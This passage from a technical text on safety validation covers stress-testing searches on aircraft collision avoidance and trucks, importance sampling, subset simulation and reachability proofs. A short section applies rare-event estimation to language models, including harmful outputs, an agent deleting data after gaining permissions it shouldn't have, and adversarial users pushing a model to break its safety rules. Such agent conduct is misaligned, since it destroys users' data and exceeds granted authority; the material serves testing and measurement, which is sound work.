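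The penalty λ on safe runs has to be large enough for the search to return a crash. Suppose the search minimizes a score, and the most likely crash scores 40 while an ordinary safe run scores 15 before the penalty. With λ = 20, the safe run scores 35, so the search returns it instead of the crash. Any λ above 25 gives the crash the lower score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the miss distance as the penalty, so the search can also rank safe runs by how close they came to failing. It doesn't score failures by severity, so once the search finds one, it looks only for a more likely one.

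Lee and colleagues developed a version for simulators that hide their state. The search chooses only the seed of the random number generator at each step. A given sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there. It stores them in a tree and improves the tree in four stages:

1. Starting from the beginning of the run, it follows seeds it has tried before. At each step it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward after that seed, N is how often the search has reached this point, n is how often it has chosen that seed, and c determines how much it favors seeds it has rarely tried.
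2. From time to time it tries a new random seed instead. The number of seeds at each point may grow only slowly, to about 25 after 100 visits, so that the search learns enough about each one.
3. When it leaves the stored tree, it finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It uses the run's total reward to update Q for every seed it followed in the tree.

Random seeds produce disturbances as often as the disturbance model specifies, so most steps look ordinary. But nearby seeds, such as 17 and 18, may produce completely different disturbances, so the search can't slightly adjust a promising disturbance as an optimizer would.

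### Stress tests of aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. They received the software as a compiled program. Each encounter lasted up to 50 one-second steps, and the search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The simulated sensors had no errors, and the pilots always followed advisories after a delay of three or five seconds.

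A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each encounter, found a near miss in 18 of them. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. The search started from situations likely to lead to a near miss and then looked for the worst behavior by the pilots, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

Many of the near misses depended on timing. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then climbed toward it. The system reversed its advice, but the correction came too late because of the pilot's delay. Most of the near misses, like this one, had several causes.

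In 100 encounters among three aircraft, the search found 25 near misses, some of which revealed an emergent failure. Katz and colleagues explain that when two aircraft coordinate, one chooses whether to go up or down and sends a message telling the other not to go the same way. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages from the other two, and it normally stays level while they fly around it. In those cases, all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search was finding real weaknesses.

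Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. They ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding a near miss in only one of the two simulations. Among 2,700 encounters, they found 10 with a near miss only under ACAS X and 22 with one only under TCAS. In larger random simulations, near misses were 17–54% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS. The cases where only ACAS X fails are still useful to its designers. ACAS X waits longer before it alerts pilots, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

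### A test on a commercial truck

Most early demonstrations on cars used simple driving software, such as the crosswalk car's Intelligent Driver Model. Warner and colleagues tested whether the methods also work on a commercial product. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving truck on a highway while the truck's sensors misreport that vehicle's position. With random sensor errors, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial software never did.

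The study compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which learns to generate dangerous sensor errors. DiFS starts with 500 runs whose errors come from the disturbance model and keeps the 30% in which the truck came closest to the other vehicle. It then trains a diffusion model on the errors from those runs. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into new examples similar to its training data. The network generates errors for the next runs, and the cycle repeats with increasingly dangerous examples.

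| Result in 300 test runs | Adaptive stress testing | DiFS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a collision | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | $0.02 | $0.52 |
| Average log-likelihood of the sensor errors in a collision | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing needed much less computation per collision, but its collisions required far less likely sensor errors, even though its objective rewards likelihood. They also tended to follow a single pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. Once the opponent has learned one reliable way to cause a crash, the objective offers little reward for finding another. DiFS found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more likely. An engineer may learn more about what goes wrong on the road from nine varied, plausible crashes than from 280 similar, implausible ones.

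In short trials, raising the penalty for a safe run from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of collisions from 45% to 96%, although not steadily, but it also lowered the log-likelihood from about −2,500 to −5,400.

Engineers cannot tell what to fix from a list of hundreds of noisy crashes. Warner and colleagues therefore looked for recurring patterns in 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which describes each sequence of errors as a mixture of a few basic patterns. Grouping these patterns gave three typical sequences, which they call "eigenfailures". Each one caused a collision in every scene where they tried it. They also found that errors in forward distance mattered more than sideways errors, and that errors just before impact had the largest effect.

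These patterns are rough summaries, as the first three components explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. The search method also affects the patterns. Some include a shift to the right that doesn't contribute to the crash and apparently only raised the opponent's reward. An engineer who treated every part of a pattern as a cause would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

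### Unrealistic and unavoidable failures

A search that allows any disturbance can nearly always produce a crash. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve into a vehicle's lane too late for any software to prevent the collision. Some of the near misses that Lee and colleagues found were of this kind. In several, an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived toward another as they were about to pass. In others, pilots maneuvered sharply in the wrong direction for five seconds before obeying an advisory.

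In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers, 16 of them about generating dangerous scenarios, to 21 practitioners at a car company and recorded their reactions. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and the company already used some similar ones. But they were concerned that two reinforcement-learning methods could produce unrealistic scenarios, because these methods reward any violation of a requirement, such as speeding. They preferred methods that learn from real traffic or limit what other road users may do.

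One particularly valued method calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, given its braking and acceleration. If the car crashes in that situation, the crash was avoidable. In simple conflicts, such as two cars meeting at a junction, this is a good answer to the objection that a search may find crashes the car could not have avoided. The calculation is much harder when many road users react to one another.

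Another remedy is to run the same scene with a different system. If TCAS avoids a near miss that ACAS X does not, the near miss was avoidable. However, a near miss that neither system avoids may also be avoidable.

Likelihoods help filter out absurd failures, but only to the extent that the disturbance model is accurate. Lee and colleagues' model made sudden maneuvers too likely because it left out the traffic alerts that warn real pilots before any advisory. Their results also show that even a very unlikely failure can be worth studying, because designers who know about it can decide deliberately whether to address it. For example, they could make ACAS X react earlier to prevent collisions after sudden maneuvers, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts.

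Avoidable crashes can be hard to tell from unavoidable ones, even with full data. Of the nine collisions that DiFS caused in its test runs, Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², its physical limit. The other five count as failures of the driving software. But the required braking did not exceed the limit until an average of 0.23 seconds before impact, so a truck that had started to brake earlier might have avoided some of the four. The sensor errors were simulated, and Warner and colleagues did not test whether the same patterns would cause trouble on a real truck.

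Besides raising concerns about realism, the practitioners at the car company said that even simple scenes have too many variables for some search methods, and that many of the proposed programs would be hard to connect to their own tools. Many of their scenarios are recordings, which a search cannot freely change. They also asked for a common framework for comparing the methods. These were first reactions in workshops at one company, and two of the researchers work for a carmaker, so the reactions are better evidence about barriers to adoption than about how well the methods work.

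### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near miss in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they say they can't tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. This uncertainty matters in practice. In the competition, a tester who used only the language model on the steam condenser would have found no failure in ten searches, yet FReaK made the same system fail in every attempt.

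The rule of three applies only to independent runs with disturbances drawn from p(x). A search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so even a thousand search runs without a failure put no upper limit on the failure probability.

A search looks for failures much more aggressively than random testing does, so finding none is a reason for some confidence in the system, provided the search was capable of finding one. Engineers can check this by running the search on a version of the system with a known flaw, such as the version before a recent repair. If it finds the old failure within its usual budget, a later search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that the system is safe. If it doesn't, the search is too weak or poorly set up.

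A search that finds one flaw may miss another that needs a longer or less obvious sequence of events. Different methods also miss different failures, so finding nothing with several methods is better evidence of safety than finding nothing in one longer search. But all of them explore only the scenes and disturbances in the simulator.

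## Estimating very small failure probabilities

Importance sampling estimates a system's failure probability by simulating from a proposal distribution, under which failures are common, and weighting each failure down according to how much more likely the proposal made it. At best, this takes hundreds of runs where plain sampling takes hundreds of millions. However, the estimate can be far too low without the usual error calculation showing it.

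### The weighted estimate

The failure probability is the average, under the disturbance model p(x), of I(x), which is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by the proposal distribution q(x) turns it into an average under q:

P_fail = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) w(x) q(x) dx, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The tester therefore draws N runs from q and calculates:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ) over all N runs

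If q makes a certain crash 1,000 times more likely than p does, each such crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failure that can happen under p can also happen under q.

In the crosswalk example with four possible outcomes, the pedestrian runs out and is hit with probability 0.001, and a sensor error causes a crash with probability 0.0001. Suppose a tester simulates only these two outcomes, each half the time. The pedestrian crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the sensor-error crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The average weight is 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0011, which is the correct failure probability.

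A short series of runs can still miss this average, because the two weights differ by a factor of ten. In general:

variance of the estimate = (E_q[w²I] − P_fail²)/N

The variance is zero if every run fails and all the weights are equal. At the crosswalk, the tester achieves this by simulating the running pedestrian in 10 of 11 runs and the sensor error in the other. Every run then has a weight of 0.0011, so a single run gives the exact answer. The ideal proposal distribution for any system is:

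q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/P_fail

Testers cannot use the optimal importance sampling proposal directly, because its formula contains P_fail, the probability they are trying to estimate. It also requires knowing every way the system can fail. Practical methods look for a proposal close to the optimal one.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts, which shows what "close" has to mean:

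variance/P_fail² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of runs that fail under q. D measures how far the mix of failures under q differs from the mix under p, and is zero if they match. Frequent failures are therefore not enough for a good estimate. Warner and colleagues trained a stress-testing opponent that made their truck collide in almost every run, but mostly in one implausible way, so r was high and D was probably very large.

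### Importance sampling on the toy system

In the toy system, where a run fails when a standard normal disturbance z exceeds 5, measuring the failure probability of 2.87 in 10 million to within 10% takes about 350 million plain runs. A natural proposal is a normal distribution with the same width, centered at 5, so that half of the runs fail. The weight is then:

w(z) = e^(12.5 − 5z)

A run with z = 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure, and one with z = 6 as only 0.025 millionths. For this proposal, E_q[w²I] equals e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, which is 5.49 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.68 times P_fail². The relative error is therefore √(5.68/N), so reaching 10% takes about 570 runs. Plain sampling would need roughly 600,000 times as many. If all failures had equal weights, 100 runs would be enough, so about 470 of the runs are needed only because the weights are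 uneven.

The proposal's width matters as well as its center. It seems sensible to fit a normal distribution to the failures themselves, but Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, show what can go wrong. With a failure threshold of 4, the best-fitting normal distribution has a center of 4.23 and a variance of only 0.047. It almost never produces the failures well above 4, so these have huge weights on the rare occasions when they appear. For a normal proposal with center μ and variance σ², the contribution of a failure at z to the variance is proportional to:

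e^(−z² + (z − μ)²/(2σ²))

If σ² is below 1/2, this grows without bound as z increases, and the estimate has infinite variance, which never happens with plain sampling. Lorek and colleagues therefore keep the proposal's variance above half that of the disturbance model. They estimated the probability that z lies beyond 4 in either direction, which is 6.33 in 100,000. Their method returned zero without this limit and 6.34 in 100,000 with it. The limit guarantees a finite variance, but that variance can still be too large for any practical number of runs.

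### A second failure region

Suppose the toy system also fails when z falls below −4.9. The probability of that is 4.79 in 10 million, so the total failure probability rises to 7.66 in 10 million. A tester who doesn't know about the new region still uses the proposal centered at 5.

That proposal produces a value below −4.9 about once in 5 × 10²² runs. After 570 runs, the tester has about 285 failures, all above 5, and an estimate of 2.87 in 10 million with a reported error of 10%. The true probability is 2.7 times this estimate. Increasing the number of runs to 57,000 reduces the reported error to 1% without correcting the estimate, which makes the wrong number look more reliable.

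The estimate is still correct on average, but only because extremely rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. If one of the 570 runs landed below −4.9, its weight would be at least 10¹⁶ and the estimated probability would exceed 20 trillion. With the missed region included, the proposal would need about 7 × 10²⁴ runs to reach 10% accuracy, whereas plain sampling needs 130 million.

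This makes importance sampling more dangerous than plain sampling, where a series of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure probability no matter which conditions cause failures. Lorek and colleagues quote the statistician Art Owen, who calls importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well".

The problem also occurs when testers let a program choose the proposal. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example with three failure regions. As failures became rarer, a method whose proposal had thin tails missed the third region and gave clearly biased estimates. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that standard adaptive methods can have the same problem when failures fall into several separate regions.

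A tester who knows about both regions can use a proposal that draws half the runs from a normal distribution centered at 5 and half from one centered at −4.9. This needs only about 600 runs for 10% accuracy.

### Checks that catch a missed region and checks that don't

Several checks are common in practice. The table applies them to the toy system with the proposal centered at 5:

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the missed region? |
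|---|---|---|
| Reported standard error | About 10% | No |
| Effective sample size of the failures | About 85 out of 285 | No |
| Average weight of all runs, which should be 1 | Typically around 0.05 | No |
| Weight of a failure at z = −5 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Yes, if someone has found such a failure |
| 100,000 plain runs with looser limits | 135 runs above 3 and 187 below −2.9 | Yes |

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls when a few large weights dominate the estimate. This makes it a good measure of how uneven the weights are among the failures the tester has seen, but it gives no information about unseen failures. Yang and colleagues point out that unseen failures can make the mismatch D arbitrarily large while the effective sample size remains high.

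The average weight is also misleading, because it doesn't show whether the runs missed a failure region. A value of 0.05 correctly indicates that the runs covered only a small part of the disturbance model. But it would be just as low if the second failure region did not exist, since the proposal also rarely samples the harmless disturbances near zero.

The two checks that work use information from outside the proposal. Testers can collect failures with several search methods and calculate each failure's weight under the proposal. An enormous weight means that the proposal gives too little probability to a known failure. Testers can also relax the definition of failure until plain sampling finds some cases. In the toy system, relaxing the definition immediately shows danger on both sides. This second check would not help with a failure that occurs without warning, such as a program that works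 normally until one exact input crashes it.

A popular safeguard is the defensive mixture, in which the tester draws a fixed share of runs from the disturbance model itself. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the absurd estimates. However, the tester is still likely to miss the same region, because with this mixture the toy system produces a value below −4.9 only once in about 21 million runs.

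The safeguard also reduces accuracy somewhat. On a test problem with two failure regions and a failure probability of 4.79 in a million, Lorek and colleagues got an average error of about 5% with a defensive mixture and 0.6% with their own method, using 100,000 runs per estimate. They acknowledge that their method may also miss failure regions.

### Why long simulations are harder

A simulated drive has a disturbance at every time step, and its weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all the steps. Small differences multiply. If the proposal shifts each of n independent standard normal disturbances by δ, the variance of the weights is:

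e^(nδ²) − 1

Shifting all 90 numbers in the three-second crosswalk scene by a modest 0.5 gives a variance of about 6 billion. Shifting only three of them gives about 1.1. A good proposal therefore changes as little as possible, and the ideal one shows where the changes belong. If P_fail(s) is the chance that a run in state s will end in failure, the ideal choice of disturbance at each step is:

q*(xₜ | sₜ) = p(xₜ | sₜ) × P_fail(sₜ₊₁)/P_fail(sₜ)

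The ideal proposal makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to how much it raises the danger. During most of an ordinary drive, no possible disturbance affects the danger, so the proposal keeps the original probabilities and the weight does not change.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by trial and error. The tester first chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable center, and then proceeds in rounds:

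1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at the start is the disturbance model.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure and keep the worst tenth. If more than a tenth failed, keep all the failures.
3. Weight each of these runs by p/q and fit a new proposal to them.
4. Repeat until the new proposal produces plenty of real failures.
5. Draw fresh runs from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

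The fit in the third step minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the ideal proposal for the current threshold and the tester's family. Ranking solves the problem of the first round, in which no run fails. With large batches, the toy system with its single failure region needs four rounds:

| Round | Center of the proposal | Threshold for the worst tenth | New center |
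|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 5 (the real threshold) | 5.19 |

The final proposal is about as efficient as the one centered at 5. If each round takes 1,000 runs, the whole procedure takes fewer than 5,000 runs, and the tester does not need to know in advance where the failures are.

The chosen family of distributions limits how good the result can be. When failures lie on both sides, a single normal distribution of fixed width may get stuck halfway between them, or move toward one side and miss the failures on the other. A mixture of several normal distributions can cover both sides, but only if early batches contain runs from both. The method also needs a score that measures how close a run came to failure.

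### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids choosing a family of distributions. It splits one very small probability into several moderate ones, which plain sampling can measure. For example, 10⁻⁶ is 0.1 multiplied by itself six times. In the toy system, a threshold of 4.75 gives a failure probability of about one in a million, and the procedure works like this:

1. Draw N runs from the disturbance model and find the level that a tenth of them exceed, which is about 1.28.
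2. Keep those runs, discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N again.
3. Change the disturbances in each copy slightly and simulate it again. If the new disturbances are less likely under p, accept the change only with probability p(new)/p(old). Reject any change that takes the run back below 1.28.
4. After enough of these changes, the copies are spread over the region above 1.28 as p prescribes. Find the level that a tenth of them exceed, about 2.33.
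5. Repeat for the next levels, at about 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. The estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Each stage adds a relative variance of about 9/N if the runs are independent, so six stages add 54/N. For an error of 10%, N has to be about 5,400. Because each stage starts with survivors from the previous one, the total is about 30,000 runs instead of 100 million. However, copies of the survivors resemble one another, which can easily double or triple the 30,000. *SCARCE* (2026) gives the general rule that subset simulation reduces the number of runs from 100/p to about N × |log₁₀ p|.

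Because the method uses no weights, it works better with large numbers of disturbances, but it can still miss a failure region. In a hypothetical case, two kinds of crash are equally likely, but one develops from situations that look almost safe early on, so only 1 in 1,000 of the first stage's survivors leads to it. With 540 survivors, there is a 58% chance that none does. The later stages cannot recover that kind of crash, so the estimate is then about half the true value.

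Lorek and colleagues compared the methods on the two-sided toy problem with a threshold of 4, using 100,000 runs per estimate. The typical error was about 27% for plain sampling, 6% for subset simulation and 0.4% for their constrained mixture of normal distributions. The problem suits a mixture well because it has one variable and two simple failure regions.

### A complete driving system on a simulated highway

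In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems. They simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The car under test was driven either by a network that relied mainly on lidar or by one that also used camera images. The other five vehicles followed a model of human drivers that the researchers had trained on recordings of traffic on that highway.

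Each run used about 400 numbers to describe how the other drivers behaved, plus every vehicle's starting position, direction and speed. O'Kelly and colleagues measured danger by the shortest time to collision during the run. To keep the weights manageable and the drivers realistic, they let the method change the drivers' behavior only slightly. The method learned to box in the test car and to speed up the vehicles behind it by about 20%.

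Dangerous runs became 2–20 times more common than in plain sampling, which is far from the 600,000-fold saving in the toy system. For the lidar-based car, the estimates with their standard errors, in events per million runs, were:

| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
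| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The gain is largest for the rarest events and disappears in the last row. The comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) that trained the proposal. If the tester had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error in the first row would have been about 4.5 instead of 8.9. The camera-based car needed fewer training runs, only 20 rounds of 1,000. For its rarest events, 50,000 runs gave a standard error of 18 per million with the cross-entropy method and 46 with plain sampling.

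In the third row, the cross-entropy estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the one from the large plain sample. Across both cars, seven of the eight published estimates are lower than those from plain sampling. A proposal that neglected some kinds of dangerous run would make the estimates too low. The evidence for this is weak, because the results for one car all come from the same runs and so tend to err together. Checking the estimates this way requires a large plain sample, which would take too many runs to be practical for a mature car.

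### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2023) reported much larger savings. In the simulator, the other vehicles normally behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in. All other behavior keeps its natural probability, so most steps leave the weight unchanged.

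Training such a network is difficult because almost all of the training data is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted every step in which a crash was not realistically possible within about a second and joined the remaining steps together. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the steps. They rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the final estimate, so causing implausible crashes brought no extra reward.

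The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. These numbers don't include the simulated drives used in training.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| A roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
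| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000-fold |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual traffic, so crashes caused no damage. The trained traffic also worked on a second simulated driving program without further training, reducing the amount of testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. Being able to reuse the traffic without retraining matters for developers who release new software every few weeks.

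Feng and colleagues checked their highway result against 234 million plain runs, which had a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million. Those runs produced about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the true rate only to within about 27%. The two methods agreed within that margin, but the comparison would not have revealed a missed type of crash that made up a tenth of the total. The track results have no such check because nobody can drive 25 million tests on a track.

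They encountered silent underestimation themselves in one variant, where the network learned only from drives generated by its current version. Crashes became steadily more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. They solved this by generating the training drives with a fixed policy.

All of these rates are for the car driving among simulated drivers. Feng and colleagues assume that traffic built from recordings represents the real world, and they vary only the vehicles and the shape of the road, not conditions such as weather.

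### Guarantees for a finite number of runs

The reported error of an importance-sampling estimate comes from the same runs as the estimate, so it is wrong when those runs lack the largest weights. Dietrich and colleagues adapted the empirical Bernstein bound to weighted runs, and it holds for any number of them. They use a defensive mixture in which a share 1 − α of the runs comes from the disturbance model, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β:

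P_fail ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results. In a test on a simulated drone that has to stay within a range of heights, a million runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. For a car with adaptive cruise control that failed in 0.8% of runs, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain sampling.

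Failures are common in both examples, and the gain would not extend to rare failures. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is about 8.6W/N even if the proposal is perfect and V is zero, so ruling out a small failure probability takes more runs than plain sampling needs under the rule of three.

Without any assumption about where failures can be, no proposal beats plain sampling at ruling them out. All possible disturbances can be divided into a million groups, each with a probability of one in a million under p. The groups' probabilities under any proposal q add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of one in a million or less under q. If all the system's failures are in that group, the tester needs at least about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which is no better than plain sampling. Importance sampling saves runs by relying on assumptions about failures,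 for example that they give some warning or resemble those that a search has found.

Under suitable assumptions, *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) gives stronger guarantees, with explicit error bounds that remain informative even with many variables. It bounds the error when no draw has an extreme weight and proves that this is very probable. But testers of a driving system whose code nobody can inspect would still have to show that the assumptions hold.

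### Rare failures of language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmful answer only once in a billion attempts. Yang and colleagues estimate such probabilities with importance sampling, treating the random token choices as the disturbances and the finished text as the trajectory.

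Specifying p is easier for language models than for cars, because testers can get the exact probability of every token from the model. For a given prompt, p therefore contains no modelling error. To estimate the failure rate in actual use, testers still need to know how often people enter each prompt.

Finding a good proposal is harder. GPT-2 Small, an older model with about 120 million parameters, has 50,257 tokens to choose from, which allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens. There is often no equivalent of the miss distance either. Whether an AI agent deleted important data has a clear answer, but a run in which it didn't rarely has a score for how close it came. Yang and colleagues therefore separate the event from the signal that guides the search:

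1. They start with a copy of the language model as the proposal and let it write a batch of 128 texts.
2. They adjust the copy's parameters to increase a signal related to the event. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the word's average log-probability at each position.
3. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's. It becomes stronger when the weights grow too uneven.
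4. After 300 rounds, they generate new texts with the copy and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

They tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2, some as rare as one in a billion. They mostly chose appearances of a particular token, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately in another way. For events in GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed at least 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even including training. In 50-token texts, about 1,100 samples from the method were equivalent to 92 million plain samples.

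The standard of accuracy was looser than in the driving studies, since an estimate only had to be within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated attempts. Training also takes too much computation to be worthwhile for events that are not very rare. When three common words had to appear in a set order, which happened once in about 390 texts, the method needed 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. For a sequence with a probability of about one in 800,000, it needed only 1/35 as much.

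Missing a failure region is as dangerous here as in driving. Yang and colleagues warn that if the search signal omits some of the ways an event can happen, the penalty cannot recover them. A signal that covers all of them is easy to write when the event is a single word. For an agent that deletes data after gaining permissions it shouldn't have, they suggest basing the signal on a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. They have not tested the method on such failures, whose true probabilities are unknown.

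*SCARCE* instead adapts subset simulation by learning a score from data. It estimates the chance that the model breaks its safety rules at each turn of a conversation when a certain share of users are trying to make it do so. When at least 1 in 1,000 users was adversarial, its estimates over five turns differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average.

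## Mathematical proof as an alternative to testing

A proof can cover every disturbance in a stated set, including those that no search would have tried. If X is the set, the claim is:

f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in X

The set X usually contains infinitely many sequences, such as all those in which the sensor error stays below 1 m, so no computer can check them one by one. Reachability analysis instead calculates with whole sets of states. It is a white-box method because it needs equations for how the system moves and decides.

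### A braking car, step by step

Suppose a car drives toward a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, starting between 19 and 29 m away. Every half second it measures the distance to within 1 m and brakes at 4 m/s² if the reading is 22 m or less. To keep the arithmetic simple, the car holds its speed during each half second, and braking lowers the speed by 2 m/s for the next half second. Once it starts to brake, it needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 m to stop. The unsafe set contains every state in which the distance is zero or less.

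The analysis tracks one range for the distance and one for the speed. At each step it combines the nearest distance with the highest speed, and the farthest distance with the lowest:

| Time | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 19 to 29 | 10 |
| 0.5 s | 14 to 24 | 8 to 10 |
| 1.0 s | 9 to 20 | 6 to 10 |
| 1.5 s | 4 to 17 | 4 to 8 |
| 2.0 s | 0 to 15 | 2 to 6 |

After two seconds, the distance range includes zero, so the analysis can't rule out a collision, but this is a false alarm. The second row includes a car 14 m away still doing 10 m/s. A car can be there at that moment only if it started at 19 m, where its reading was at most 20 m, so it has already braked to 8 m/s. The analysis misses this because it stores distance and speed as separate ranges.

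The ranges are an over-approximation, meaning they contain every state the car can reach and some it can't. If they never overlap the unsafe set, the car is safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) emphasize in *Closing the Loop* that the result is inconclusive if they do overlap.

One remedy is to split the starting range and analyze each piece separately:

| Starting distance | Smallest distance the analysis allows |
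|---|---|
| 19 to 21 m | 4 m |
| 21 to 23 m | 1 m |
| 23 to 25 m | 3 m |
| 25 to 27 m | 0 m (inconclusive) |
| 27 to 29 m | 2 m |

Splitting the fourth piece again, at 26 m, gives smallest distances of 5 m and 1 m. This completes the proof that the car stops at least 1 m short of the obstacle from any starting point in the range, with any sequence of errors up to 1 m.

Splitting requires a lot of computation when the state has many variables. Dividing each of an aircraft's 12 state variables into five ranges gives 244 million pieces. Tools can also track how the variables depend on one another, or work backwards from the unsafe set, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that highly precise methods scale poorly.

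### From single decisions to whole flights

The first well-known proofs about neural networks in a safety-critical system concerned ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to replace a lookup table about 1,000 times larger. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a network with 300 neurons can behave in up to 2³⁰⁰ ways, each described by linear equations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. It could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

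These proofs covered single decisions, such as whether the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They didn't show that the aircraft would miss each other, because the turn could come too late or the network could change its advice a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed whole encounters. They started from every possible near mid-air collision and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the command that led to the near miss. They repeated this process, going back one second at a time, until they reached the edge of the system's range, about 11.5 miles. Rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid left a finite number of cases to run.

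Their search found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also failed. They had assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These are favorable conditions, so an aircraft that fails under them cannot be considered safe under harder ones. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

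### What closed-loop tools can handle now

ARCH-COMP, which runs the falsification contest, also compares tools that try to prove closed-loop systems safe. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 test systems, whose controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Most of the proofs cover between 10 and 50 decisions by the controller. The systems were the same as in 2025, and so, essentially, were the results. Three of them show the range:

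| System | Hidden neurons | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes suddenly | 100 | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
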